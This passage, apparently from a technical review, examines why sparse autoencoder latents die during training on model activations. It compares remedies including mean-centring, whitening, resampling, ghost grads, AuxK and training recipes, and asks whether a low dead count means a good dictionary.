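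The result depends on normalising each token's activation before computing $\gamma$, as Simon and colleagues did. Multiplying an activation by a positive number changes neither the sign nor the ranking of the initial pre-activations, so it can't affect which latents are dead. But a few tokens with very large activations inflate $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ and make $\gamma$ look small. In the image model DINOv3-7B, normalising raised $\gamma$ by a factor of up to 17. Without normalisation, the layers with higher $\gamma$ tended to have fewer dead latents, with a correlation of −0.61.

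The formula for death by ReLU predicts too many dead latents when activations have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. At layer 29 of ESM3, the largest value of the input-dependent term was typically 8 standard deviations above its mean, while the formula assumes 4.26. A latent with a shift of −6 standard deviations should be dead according to the formula, but a few unusual tokens make it fire. Replacing 4.26 with 8 at $\gamma=10$ lowers the predicted share of dead latents from 34% to 21%. In the affected layers of ESM3 and ESM2-650M, the observed shares were 5–15% below the prediction.

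Outlier severity also can't explain why the share of dead latents for Claude 3 Sonnet rose steeply with dictionary size. Those SAEs all use a ReLU and take their input from the same layer, and the formula for when a ReLU latent dies doesn't include the number of latents. If a large mean were the main cause, the smallest dictionary should have had as large a share of dead latents as the largest.

### Why training repairs the damage so slowly

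An SAE that subtracts a shared bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ from its input could cancel the shift by moving that bias to $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. Training moves it in that direction, but slowly. On artificial activations with $\gamma$ up to 5, the bias covered about 99% of the distance within 200,000 steps. After two million steps, it had covered about 90% at $\gamma=20$ but only 50–70% at $\gamma \geq 30$, where 75–90% of latents were still dead.

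Only latents with negative pre-activations on every token have to wait for the bias, but they hold up the whole recovery.

Part of the reason is that Adam limits how far the bias can move in each step. At a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the highest that Simon and colleagues tried, 100,000 steps can move an entry of the bias by about 100, while the mean activation of AlphaFold3 has a length of about 80,000. After 100,000 steps on AlphaFold3, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the distance to the mean. Encoder weights don't have this problem, because the input multiplies them. On a dimension with a value of 1,000, changing a weight by 0.001 shifts the pre-activation by 1.

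This also means $\gamma$ alone doesn't determine how long recovery takes. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of their latents dead. But AlphaFold3's mean activation is 160 times as long as ESM3's. After the same amount of training, 98% of AlphaFold3's latents were still dead, compared with 83% for ESM3.

The live latents further slow the bias's movement toward the mean. Those that fire on every token soon learn to reconstruct the mean, which removes most of the error that was pushing the bias toward it. Simon and colleagues checked this at $\gamma=20$ by freezing everything except the bias. The bias then covered 99% of the distance to the mean in about 120,000 steps, whereas in normal training it had covered only 87% after a million.

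AuxK, the auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to predict the SAE's reconstruction error, doesn't solve this problem. It applies a ReLU to their pre-activations, so a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every token still gets no gradient. It also doesn't make the bias learn noticeably faster.

AuxK prevents new deaths among live latents, which can shrink below zero on every token after rebuilding the mean. At $\gamma=14$, these deaths offset 29% of the revivals of outranked latents, and at $\gamma=30$ they offset nearly all of them. AuxK gives outranked latents a gradient that helps keep them above zero, which prevents almost all of these deaths up to a $\gamma$ of about 20. By $\gamma=30$, the shifts are too large for it to help. Most of the latents that are negative on every token were dead before training began, so preventing new deaths would do little for them.

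### Starting the bias at the mean

Mean-centring removes the shift by setting $\mathbf{b}_d$ to the mean activation before training. This cut the initial share of dead latents from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. During training on the middle layer of ESM3, the share reached about 75% in the uncentred SAE and levelled off at about 25% with AuxK, but stayed near zero in the centred SAE. Because mean-centring changes only the offset, these results support the causal explanation more directly than the correlations do.

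The ordinary average can be the wrong point on which to centre the activations. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with enormous activations pull the average far from a typical token. At one layer of DINOv3-B, subtracting the average raised the share of dead latents from 58% to 92%. Simon and colleagues instead use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, because a few extreme tokens barely move it. It left no dead latents at that layer, and 500 tokens were enough to compute it. OpenMOSS's guide to training SAEs, *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, also recommends starting from the geometric median.

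A different initialisation can have much the same effect. In January 2025, Anthropic described setting the shared bias to zero and choosing each latent's own bias so that the latent fires at a target rate, which would be 1% in a dictionary of one million latents. A latent with a large negative shift then gets a large positive bias that cancels the shift. Anthropic's researchers thought this step was important for avoiding dead latents, but they had not extensively tested each of their choices separately.

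Centring also improved the latents that survived. On artificial activations with $\gamma=40$, Simon and colleagues compared each true direction with the most similar direction in the dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without, where 1 is a perfect match.

On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73. A concept counted as captured if at least one latent detected it with an F1 score above 0.7. (F1 combines the share of a latent's detections that are right with the share of the concept's occurrences that it finds.) If about three-quarters of the larger dictionary was dead, as in the training run on the same layer, both SAEs had around 2,000 live latents. The gap would then have to come from the uncentred latents being worse detectors, not from a difference in the number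 of live latents. This comparison is rough because the training run used a different $k$.

Having fewer dead latents does not necessarily make an SAE better. On ESM3, normalising each activation and rescaling it to a fixed size lowered the share of dead latents to about 20%, but the resulting SAE captured fewer concepts than the baseline.

Simon and colleagues mainly studied TopK autoencoders on the residual stream. Their formulas describe death at initialisation and explain little about latents that die later from a high learning rate or strong sparsity pressure. Centring still helped JumpReLU autoencoders on some models. On the image model DINOv2-L, for example, it cut the dead share from 63% to zero. On AlphaFold3 the dead share also reached zero, but the number of latents firing per token (L0) rose above 640, against a target of 64, so centring did not really solve the problem there.

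### When activations vary in only a few directions

On Evo1, a model of DNA, centring only reduced the share of latents that were dead initially from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Evo1's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but four principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, account for 99% of the variance.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that centred activations vary along a single direction, so that each token has one coordinate $s$. The pre-activation of latent $i$ is then $a_i s$, where $a_i$ measures how closely the latent aligns with that direction. The 64 latents with the largest $a_i$ fire on every token with a positive $s$, and the 64 with the most negative $a_i$ fire on every token with a negative $s$. No other latent ever fires, so 98.4% of a dictionary of 8,192 is dead, even though every latent has a positive pre-activation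 on some tokens.

To measure this concentration, Simon and colleagues use the effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big),$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the variance along component $j$. If the variance is spread evenly over $m$ directions, the effective rank is exactly $m$. For Evo1 it is about 3.

They say that centring leaves many dead latents when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. Their own results show that a rank this low is a warning sign but doesn't reliably predict many dead latents. The first layer of ESM3, with an effective rank of 1.4% of the number of dimensions, had 21% dead latents after centring, but the first layer of DINOv2-L, at 1.3%, had only 2%.

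PCA whitening removes the imbalance in variance. It rotates centred activations so that each coordinate follows one principal component, then rescales every coordinate to have a variance of one. On Evo1, Simon and colleagues applied this rescaling gradually, and the share of dead latents fell steadily from 73%, reaching zero a little over halfway to full whitening. Rescaling the original dimensions without the rotation only lowered the share to 49%, because the correlations between dimensions remained.

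The drawback is that reconstruction error in a direction with very little variance now counts as much as error in the direction with the most. If the small variations are mostly noise, the SAE uses latents to represent noise. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) avoids this change to the loss by undoing the whitening before computing the reconstruction error.

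Whitening has been tested on two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In ReLU autoencoders, it raised the accuracy of the best single latent on simple classification tasks from 0.757 to 0.812, but lowered the explained variance from 0.813 to 0.772. TopK autoencoders showed a similar gain in accuracy but no significant improvement on two tests of whether latents separate concepts cleanly. There is therefore some evidence that whitening has benefits beyond its effect on dead latents, though they depend on the type of autoencoder.

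### Why attention outputs have so many dead latents

Wang and colleagues found a milder concentration in attention outputs, which transformer layers add to the residual stream. In several families of language models, the effective rank of these outputs is about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for most residual streams. They attribute much of the difference to the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs, because it strongly shrinks some directions.

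The next table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64.

| Layer | Attention: effective rank | Attention: dead | Residual stream: effective rank | Residual stream: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 75.7% | 89% | 0.06% |
| 15 | 61% | 54.7% | 88% | 8.0% |
| 23 | 65% | 56.7% | 89% | 0.09% |

The attention outputs have lower ranks and far more dead latents, but rank can't be the whole explanation. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet their shares of dead latents differ by a factor of nearly 90.

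Wang and colleagues leave the causal question open. They also started both biases at zero, so a large mean may have killed some of these latents. Their effective rank would not reveal this, because they subtract the mean before computing it. (Their percentages are not comparable with those of Simon and colleagues either, since they use standard deviations where Simon and colleagues use variances, and this gives higher ranks for the same data.)

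Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes the starting weights and leaves the activations alone. It works as follows:

1. Collect activations, subtract their mean and find the principal components.
2. Keep the top components, by default 768 out of 4,096.
3. Give each latent a random decoder direction, then remove the part of it that lies outside those components.
4. Copy the decoder directions into the encoder.

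Every latent then starts in a part of the space where the activations vary substantially. On the attention output at layer 15, with $k=50$, the number of dead latents out of 32,768 fell from about 16,000 to 4, compared with 55 for AuxK. The reconstruction error was slightly lower than with AuxK. Restricting the latents to a random subspace of the same kind made the results worse, so the choice of directions matters. Wang and colleagues rated 50 latents from each SAE without knowing which method had produced them, and found no clear difference in how consistent the latents' meanings were.

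The method has little effect on residual streams that already vary in most directions. It also fails when training starts with many active latents per token and gradually reduces that number, because the directions then drift out of the chosen subspace before competition becomes severe. In very large dictionaries, it leaves more dead latents than AuxK unless combined with SparseAdam, although its reconstruction error is still lower.

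The default of 768 components is far too many for Evo1, where a few components dominate. Simon and colleagues found a low share of dead latents only when they kept one or two components. All the latents then start on a single line or in a single plane, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

### Overlapping directions and models with few concepts

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute dead latents to overlap between dictionary directions. When directions overlap heavily, a small change in the activation can change which latents give the best sparse reconstruction under an L1 penalty. They argue that a single-layer encoder can't follow such abrupt changes, which leaves some latents dead.

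Chaudhry and colleagues built artificial activations from 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions. Each direction was a mixture of its own random direction and one component common to all. When the common component was strong, over 95% of the latents in TopK autoencoders died at typical sparsity levels. A modified penalty, designed to make the sparse code more stable, reduced this to about 41%.

But a strong common component also gives the activations a large mean if the concepts' weights are always positive, or puts most of the variance along one direction if the weights take both signs. Either condition can kill latents in a TopK autoencoder before training starts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of overlapping directions. Repeating it with centred and whitened activations would help separate these effects.

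Some models may also have few concepts to find. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) trained SAEs on small networks that had learned a simple task by reinforcement learning. The SAEs had many dead latents, and the number of dead latents was consistent across the networks that performed best. DuPlessie suggests that the number of live latents may be close to the number of concepts the task requires, and that more would not help.

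This is plausible for a toy task, but similar networks could also have similar dead counts because their activation means are similar. Measuring $\gamma$ and retraining with centred activations would be a quick way to check. If many of the dead latents became active and detected something useful, the original number of live latents did not measure how many concepts the network had.

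## How do resampling and auxiliary losses revive latents, and how well?

The ordinary training loss gives a dead latent no gradient, so reviving one requires an extra mechanism. Resampling overwrites the latent's weights. An auxiliary loss instead adds a second term to the training loss, which can give the latent a gradient while it is inactive. Since 2024, training recipes have also included measures to prevent latents from dying.

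### Resampling gives dead latents new weights

The idea is older than SAEs. K-SVD, a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2006, replaced directions that it hardly used with the training example that the dictionary represented worst. Bricken and colleagues did something similar in a run of one million training steps:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
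2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale that input to length one and make it the latent's dictionary direction.
5. Point the latent's encoder row the same way, with 0.2 times the average length of the live rows, and set its bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for every weight that changed.

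Step 3 strongly favours the inputs with the highest loss. The loss is mostly squared error, so an input with a residual twice as long has about four times the loss and 16 times the chance of selection. A latent that starts on such an input can reduce a large error, so it passes the survival test under an L1 penalty more easily. However, its direction copies the whole input and not just the residual, so if live latents already reconstruct half of that input, the new latent partly duplicates them until training corrects it.

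The short encoder row and zero bias make the new latent fire weakly, so it interferes less with the rest of the SAE. Bricken and colleagues call both settings crucial for this reason. On the input chosen for it, the new latent's activation is about a fifth of what it would be if its encoder row pointed the same way but had the typical length for a live latent.

The loss jumps after each round of resampling, and resampling too often makes training diverge. One reason may be that resampled latents start with an encoder bias of zero. Such a latent fires on any token whose activation has a positive dot product with its encoder row, which is roughly half of all tokens if the activations are centred. Each misplaced output is weak and does little harm, but the errors from thousands of them add up.

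Adam may make this worse. It corrects for running averages that start at zero, but in common implementations the correction depends on a step count that all latents share. If a latent's averages are reset to zero at step 25,000, the correction has almost no effect. With the usual settings, the latent's updates can be several times the learning rate for about a hundred steps.

Resampling adds almost no computation. Each check computes the loss on 819,200 inputs, or 100 batches, so the four checks add 400 batches of loss computation to a million training steps. But the last check comes a tenth of the way through the run, so a latent that dies after that stays dead.

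A more serious drawback is that resampling can replace rare latents and erase what they have learned. A latent with a density of $10^{-8}$ has a 36% chance of not firing in one 12,500-step window, so the chance that at least one of the four checks replaces it is 83%. At a density of $10^{-7}$ the risk is negligible. If an auxiliary loss is wrongly applied to a rare latent, it changes the latent's weights only slightly, although it does so at every step.

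If activations have a large mean, copying raw inputs would give all the resampled latents nearly the same direction. For example, when the mean is 15 times as large as the variation, two typical inputs have a cosine similarity of over 0.99. It therefore makes sense to subtract the mean before copying.

Bricken and colleagues found that resampling lowered the loss and produced more latents in the interpretable part of the density histogram. It also worked better than giving dead latents new random weights, so the benefit depends partly on how the new weights are chosen. They did not support this or their other training advice with rigorous ablations.

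Gao and colleagues provide outside evidence. They resampled four times when training ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 as baselines for their own TopK autoencoders. The baselines generally had few dead latents, about as many as the TopK autoencoders or fewer. Resampling seems to have been less effective in very large dictionaries. Anthropic reported in January 2024 that more than half the latents in such dictionaries could easily be dead despite resampling.

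### Ghost grads and the gain that disappeared

Anthropic's proposed replacement was ghost grads, an auxiliary loss that runs a second pass through the SAE using only the dead latents. At each training step, it works as follows:

1. Flag the latents that have not fired for 2 million tokens.
2. Compute their outputs with an exponential in place of the ReLU, and add them up.
3. Scale the sum to half the length of the reconstruction residual.
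4. Compute the squared error between the residual and this scaled sum.
5. Scale that error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error, and add it to the loss.

Training treats both scale factors as constants. Write $\mathbf{r}$ for the residual, $\mathbf{g}=s\sum_j e^{z_j}\mathbf{d}_j$ for the scaled sum, and $c$ for the factor in the last step. The gradient on the pre-activation of a dead latent $i$ is then

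$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial z_i}=-2\,c\,s\,e^{z_i}\;\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{g}).$$

An exponential is positive everywhere, so this gradient reaches even a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every token. Training raises the pre-activation if the latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ points toward the part of the residual that $\mathbf{g}$ doesn't yet explain, and lowers it otherwise. The same loss turns $\mathbf{d}_i$ toward that part.

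Anthropic's reason for the factor of one half is that it always leaves the dead latents' output too short, so training tends to lengthen it by raising their pre-activations. But this happens only if the output is within 60 degrees of the residual. The dead latents' gradients add up to a total upward push on the pre-activations proportional to $\cos\varphi-\tfrac12$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the output $\mathbf{g}$ and the residual $\mathbf{r}$, and this is negative at larger angles. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to the residual, so the average push is downward at first, and the latents' directions have to turn before most of their pre-activations can rise.

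In Anthropic's first experiments, ghost grads left very few dead latents, often none. The SAEs did as well as resampled ones with the same number of live latents, or better. Training with ghost grads took about twice the computation at the same width. If half the latents in a resampled dictionary are dead, a dictionary half as wide trained with ghost grads has as many live latents and takes about the same computation. On this estimate, ghost grads save computation only when more than half the resampled latents would be dead.

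The case for ghost grads weakened within weeks. In February 2024, Anthropic described a bug that had marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, so the auxiliary loss acted on all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost grads had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones in initial experiments, and Anthropic's researchers wrote that they did not have a good understanding of when the method helped.

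Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* offers a likely explanation for the bug. Step 3 fixes the total length of the dead latents' output, however many there are. A single dead latent therefore gets the whole gradient, and its update is about 1,000 times as large as it would be if 1,000 dead latents shared that gradient. Marking every latent as dead divides the gradient among all of them and keeps each update small, which may be why the bug helped.

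The remedy was to multiply the auxiliary loss by the fraction of latents that are dead, so that the push on each dead latent no longer depends on how many others are dead. With this change, treating all latents as dead at the start of training gave no further benefit, as the explanation predicts.

Google DeepMind compared the methods on models ranging from a one-layer model to one with 2.8 billion parameters. It measured how well the language model predicted text, at a given L0, when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation. The original ghost grads kept latents alive and beat training without any remedy, but they usually did worse than resampling, so a low dead count did not guarantee a better SAE. The rescaled version roughly matched resampling.

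The comparison also depended on where in the model the activations came from. Resampling did relatively better on the neurons of an MLP, the block of ordinary neurons in each transformer layer, and ghost grads did better on the MLP's output. This is odd because the output is a linear function of the neurons. Google DeepMind suggests that better tuning at each site might remove the difference, so small gaps between the two methods may be weak evidence that either is better.

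In the replication, training failed when the L1 penalty was very small, though the resulting SAEs would have had too many active latents to be useful anyway. Training also diverged occasionally when a latent counted as dead fired strongly, because the exponential of a large pre-activation is enormous. Capping the exponential at one fixed this without changing the gradient for silent latents.

Google DeepMind also measured a smaller slowdown from ghost grads than Anthropic did. Each gradient update took 50% longer, but total training time rose by about 25% or less because loading data takes time too. With updates 50% slower, ghost grads would break even with resampling once a third of the resampled latents were dead.

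By March 2024, Anthropic had fixed other bugs and changed its training setup, and no longer saw meaningful improvements from several earlier interventions. A month later, it reported that neither ghost grads nor resampling had improved the loss in the new setup. The original gain was probably real, but it depended on a setup in which many latents died, and the other changes left few dead latents to revive.

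### AuxK trains the best dead latents on the residual

Gao and colleagues kept the central idea of ghost grads and simplified the rest. Their auxiliary loss, AuxK, takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the highest pre-activations on each token and trains them to rebuild the residual:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\alpha\,\|\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the residual and $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is its reconstruction from the selected latents. Gao and colleagues typically use an $\alpha$ of 1/32 and a $k_{\text{aux}}$ of 512, a power of two close to half the dimension of GPT-2's activations. They found that neither value needs careful tuning.

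A latent can have a positive pre-activation on every token but always rank too low for TopK to select it. AuxK counts such a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without being selected. The latent then receives a gradient from the auxiliary loss on tokens where its pre-activation is among the highest of the dead latents. If its direction overlaps with the part of the residual that the other selected dead latents leave unexplained, its pre-activation rises, and TopK may eventually select it. The main loss then trains it like any other latent.

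AuxK increases training compute by only about 10% because it reuses the encoder's pre-activations, and computing those is the most compute-intensive part of a pass through a wide SAE. At large scale, the auxiliary loss was very occasionally NaN, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero on those steps to keep the run from collapsing.

They combined AuxK with matched initialization, in which each latent's encoder row starts out parallel to its decoder direction. If the encoder and decoder weights are unrelated, an untrained latent's output is as likely to point away from the input as toward it, and when it points away, the loss pushes the latent's activation down. With matched weights, a new latent fires on inputs that overlap with its own direction, which helps early in training, when the residual is still close to the whole input.

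The ablation used an SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2 and a $k$ of 32. Without AuxK or matched initialization, the number of dead latents grew during training, reaching up to 90% of the total. With either or both, the number spiked early and then generally fell for the rest of training. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to using the two together. Matched initialization also lowered the reconstruction error substantially.

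Gao and colleagues then trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and 7% of its latents, more than a million, were dead at the end. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which was twice as wide, had 65% dead latents, but the two SAEs differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to AuxK alone. Gao and colleagues also lacked the compute to train their SAE to convergence. Dead latents declined over time in the ablation, so more training might have lowered the 7%.

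AuxK's main limitation is that it does not help latents whose pre-activations are negative on every token, so models with a large mean activation also need their activations centred. Ghost grads can in principle help these latents because they use an exponential activation.

AuxK also works for other kinds of dictionary. A cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the SAE that encodes the input of each MLP into latents and uses them to predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on the 36 layers of the language model Qwen3-8B-Base, with 32,768 latents per layer. Their version of AuxK ranks the dead latents of all layers together and trains the top 360 to rebuild the remaining errors at every layer. At the end of training, about 3% of the latents were dead, counted over a window of 8.2 million tokens.

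This result shows that AuxK can work without matched initialization, because Zhuo and colleagues gave the encoder and decoder independent random weights. But they also started training with 3,600 active latents per token and reduced this to 360 over the first quarter of the run. When more latents can be active on each token, a latent is less likely to be outranked on every token, so this schedule may have prevented many deaths before AuxK had to reverse them. They did not train a version without AuxK to separate the two effects.

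### Recipes that try to keep latents alive

In April 2024, Anthropic published a training recipe for ReLU autoencoders with no revival step at all. Less than 1% of the latents were dead at the end, judged on 10 million samples. The main changes were these:

- The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, the same matching that Gao and colleagues chose.
- The L1 coefficient $\lambda$ rises from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training.
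- The learning rate, by default $5\times10^{-5}$, falls to zero over the last 20%.
- Training clips gradients that are unusually large.
- The sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's value by the length of its dictionary direction, and that length is free to change.

Anthropic's researchers considered the new penalty the most important change. Without the factor for the length of a latent's direction, an SAE could lower the penalty by halving the latent's value and doubling that length, which leaves the reconstruction the same. The earlier method prevented this by fixing all lengths at one, but the new penalty makes that constraint unnecessary. It is less clear why this should reduce deaths in particular, and Anthropic did not test every change separately.

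The gradual rise in $\lambda$ is more clearly connected to dead latents, because it makes the survival test under an L1 penalty easier at first. Half of random directions pass when $\lambda$ is zero, and 31% would still pass when it reaches 1, but only 0.6% would pass if training started at the full default of 5. With the default of 200,000 steps, the increase takes 10,000 steps, which gives latents some time to find a useful direction before the penalty reaches full strength.

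The low dead count did not hold at every scale. Anthropic reported no problems with dictionaries of up to a few million latents on models of various sizes. But a month later, Templeton and colleagues reported far more dead latents in the two larger Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, even though their settings match the April recipe in several respects. Prevention alone was evidently not enough for a large dictionary on a large model.

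In January 2025, Anthropic added a penalty that acts on latents while they are silent. It belongs to a JumpReLU autoencoder, in which latent $i$ has the threshold $\theta_i$. The printed formula for this "pre-act loss" is

$$\mathcal{L}_P=\lambda_P\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\theta_i-f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\| ,$$

with a $\lambda_P$ of $3\times10^{-6}$. Anthropic found it extremely helpful for reducing dead latents and explains that it supplies a gradient whenever a latent is inactive.

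Taken literally, though, the formula can't do that for the encoder. It defines $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ as the latent's value after the threshold, which is zero for a silent latent whatever its pre-activation. The penalty on a silent latent is therefore $\lambda_P\theta_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, which training can reduce only by lowering the threshold or shortening the direction. The threshold stays above zero, so a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every token would remain dead.

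Replacing $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ with the pre-activation $z_i$ fixes the problem. Every token on which the latent doesn't fire then pushes $z_i$ up, until $z_i$ reaches the threshold. This is very probably the intended version, because it fits both the name of the loss and Anthropic's explanation. Anyone who implements the loss should check which version their code computes.

The coefficient is tiny because latents are inactive on most tokens. A latent with a density of $10^{-5}$ is inactive on 99,999 of every 100,000 tokens, so a larger penalty would outweigh the signal from the few tokens on which it fires. The small penalty can still revive dead latents because Adam divides each gradient by its recent size. When a weight receives no other gradient, even a very small one can move it by about the learning rate at every step. At Anthropic's default learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, a dead latent's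 bias could rise by about 1 over 5,000 steps.

Unlike AuxK, this penalty does not use the residual. It raises a latent's pre-activation until the latent fires, and the main loss then trains the latent to be useful. This should also revive latents that AuxK misses because their pre-activations are negative on every token, but the penalty itself does not push revived latents toward useful features.

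The same recipe initializes the biases so that each latent fires at a target rate at the start of training. In a dictionary of $m$ latents the rate is $10{,}000/m$, so about 10,000 latents fire on each input at first. The sparsity penalty rises over all of training instead of the first 5%, so the dictionary becomes sparse gradually.

An outside test of the pre-act loss gave a much worse result. Zhuo and colleagues used it for the JumpReLU version of their cross-layer transcoder, and 41.2% of the latents were dead, compared with about 3% for the TopK versions with AuxK. But their transcoders have no encoder biases, so this version could not include the bias initialization. It also used a different sparsity penalty from Anthropic's. Many latents died if this penalty reduced the number of active latents too quickly, and Zhuo and colleagues had to tune it over repeated runs. The result is good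 evidence that the pre-act loss doesn't work in every setup, but it can't show whether AuxK is the better remedy, because the JumpReLU and TopK versions also differed in activation function and sparsity penalty.

### Changing the optimizer or setting a target rate

Other remedies address Adam's momentum, which keeps pushing down a latent that has just gone silent. The push lasts for about 100 steps when $\beta_1$ is 0.99 and ends at once when it is zero. Google DeepMind found that changing $\beta_1$ from 0.99 to zero sometimes improved its SAEs and never made them worse, and adopted zero as its default. It again measured how well the language model performed with the reconstructions, so the improvement may not have come from fewer dead latents. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic stopped seeing any difference between the two values after changing its setup.

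SparseAdam, the optimizer that worked well for Wang and colleagues at large widths, makes no update to a latent when its gradient is zero. It therefore also ends the push at once, which removes one way for latents to die, but it can't revive them.

Lowering the learning rate late in training may also help. Gao and colleagues noticed that the number of dead latents tended to fall when they did this in runs stopped before convergence, though they describe the observation as anecdotal. They found that such schedules did not consistently speed up convergence.

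A more direct approach is to penalise each latent for firing at the wrong rate. Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes on sparse autoencoders did this by setting a target for each hidden unit's average activation, such as 0.05, and adding a penalty that grew as the average moved away from it. Those units used a smooth activation function that always passes on some gradient. With a ReLU or a JumpReLU, the penalty would have to act on the pre-activation, because otherwise its gradient would not reach dead latents.

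A single target rate is also a poor fit for language, where some concepts are thousands of times as common as others. Suppose the target is $10^{-5}$ and a latent detects a concept with a density of $10^{-7}$. To meet the target, the latent would have to fire 100 times as often as the concept occurs, so at least 99% of its firings would be false positives. Anthropic's bias initialization avoids this because it sets only the starting rate, and training can then move each latent to a different density.

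### Comparing the remedies

These methods are hard to rank from the published results because few experiments change only the remedy. Simple artificial tests may not be enough to rank them either. When Google DeepMind trained SAEs on a small model with known concepts, the SAEs typically recovered the concepts perfectly without resampling or ghost grads, leaving nothing for a remedy to improve. Resampling was necessary only in some configurations, where the model had many more concepts than dimensions.

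The best-supported choice for a TopK autoencoder is AuxK with matched initialization. It adds little compute, has been tested in a direct ablation, and left few dead latents at a width where other methods have struggled. There is less evidence on methods for ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, and most of it comes from Anthropic's informal research notes.

| Remedy | Latents it can reach | Extra cost | Best evidence |
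|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Any latent flagged as dead, but it also erases rare latents flagged by mistake | Almost none, apart from spikes in the loss | Few dead latents in the GPT-2 baselines of Gao and colleagues; over half could still be dead in very large SAEs |
| Ghost grads | Any latent flagged as dead, in principle including those that are negative on every token | 50% to 100% per training step | Matched resampling after Google DeepMind rescaled the loss; no gain in Anthropic's later setup |
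| AuxK with matched initialization | Dead latents with a positive pre-activation on some tokens | About 10% | Up to 90% dead without either measure on GPT-2; 7% dead with both at 16 million latents on GPT-4 |
| April 2024 recipe | Live latents only | None | Under 1% dead according to Anthropic; far more in the larger Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries |
| Pre-act loss with bias initialization | Any silent latent, if the loss uses the pre-activation | Probably small | Anthropic found both helpful, without a published ablation; 41.2% dead in a transcoder that used only the loss |
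| SparseAdam | Live latents only | Not reported | Under 1% dead among one million latents, with an initialization fitted to the data |

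## Does a low count of dead latents mean a good dictionary?

Researchers often judge a remedy by how many latents it leaves dead. A high count usually means that training went badly, but a low count is much weaker evidence that it went well. A latent counts as alive if it fires just once during the test, and it can do that without detecting anything useful.

### What dead latents cost

An SAE computes every latent's pre-activation before determining which latents fire, so a dead latent uses as much encoder computation as a live one. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, about two-thirds of that computation would go to dead latents.

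Dead latents also make a dictionary smaller than it looks. If 90% of 2 million latents are dead, the SAE has only 200,000 usable directions. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 autoencoders from the number of latents and $k$. At $k=32$, it predicts an error of about 34% of the variance for 2 million latents and 40% for 200,000. The actual increase could be larger, because the formula describes dictionaries trained until they stop improving, and the 200,000 latents left after most have died may reconstruct less accurately than a dictionary of that size trained this way.

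Fewer dead latents and better reconstructions often go together. In *Aligned Training* (2026), about 20% of latents were dead in ordinary ReLU autoencoders with 4,096 latents. A training constraint reduced this to nearly zero, and the language model's predictions also suffered less when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. But the constraint may have improved the live latents directly, as mean-centring did for Simon and colleagues, so the extra live latents may not explain the gain.

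More live latents don't help with every task, either. *Explanations that Transfer* compares dictionaries of several widths for ranking medical documents. With up to 256 active latents, the smallest dictionary matched or beat the larger ones on all six datasets.

### Live latents that add little

Gao and colleagues' ReLU baselines had about as few dead latents as their TopK autoencoders. But the baselines reconstructed activations worse at the same width and L0, and the gap grew with dictionary size.

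Shrinkage from the L1 penalty explains part of the gap. Gao and colleagues kept each SAE's choice of active latents and recomputed only their values. This improved the ReLU autoencoders but did not close the gap. The rest must come from worse directions or a worse choice of which latents to activate, and neither affects the dead count.

Even their best dictionary, a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 with only 7% of its latents dead, lost much of the information in the model's activations. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

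A live latent may also be a near-copy of another. Suppose reconstructing an activation requires a value of 4 along some direction. One latent can supply it, or two identical latents can supply 2 each. The reconstruction and the L1 penalty are the same either way, so removing the copy wouldn't lower the loss. TopK discourages two copies from firing together, because they take up two of the $k$ places, but each can still fire on different occurrences of the same concept. Anthropic wrote in April 2024 that its earlier training setup frequently gave large dictionaries either many dead features, "many nearly identical features" or a higher loss.

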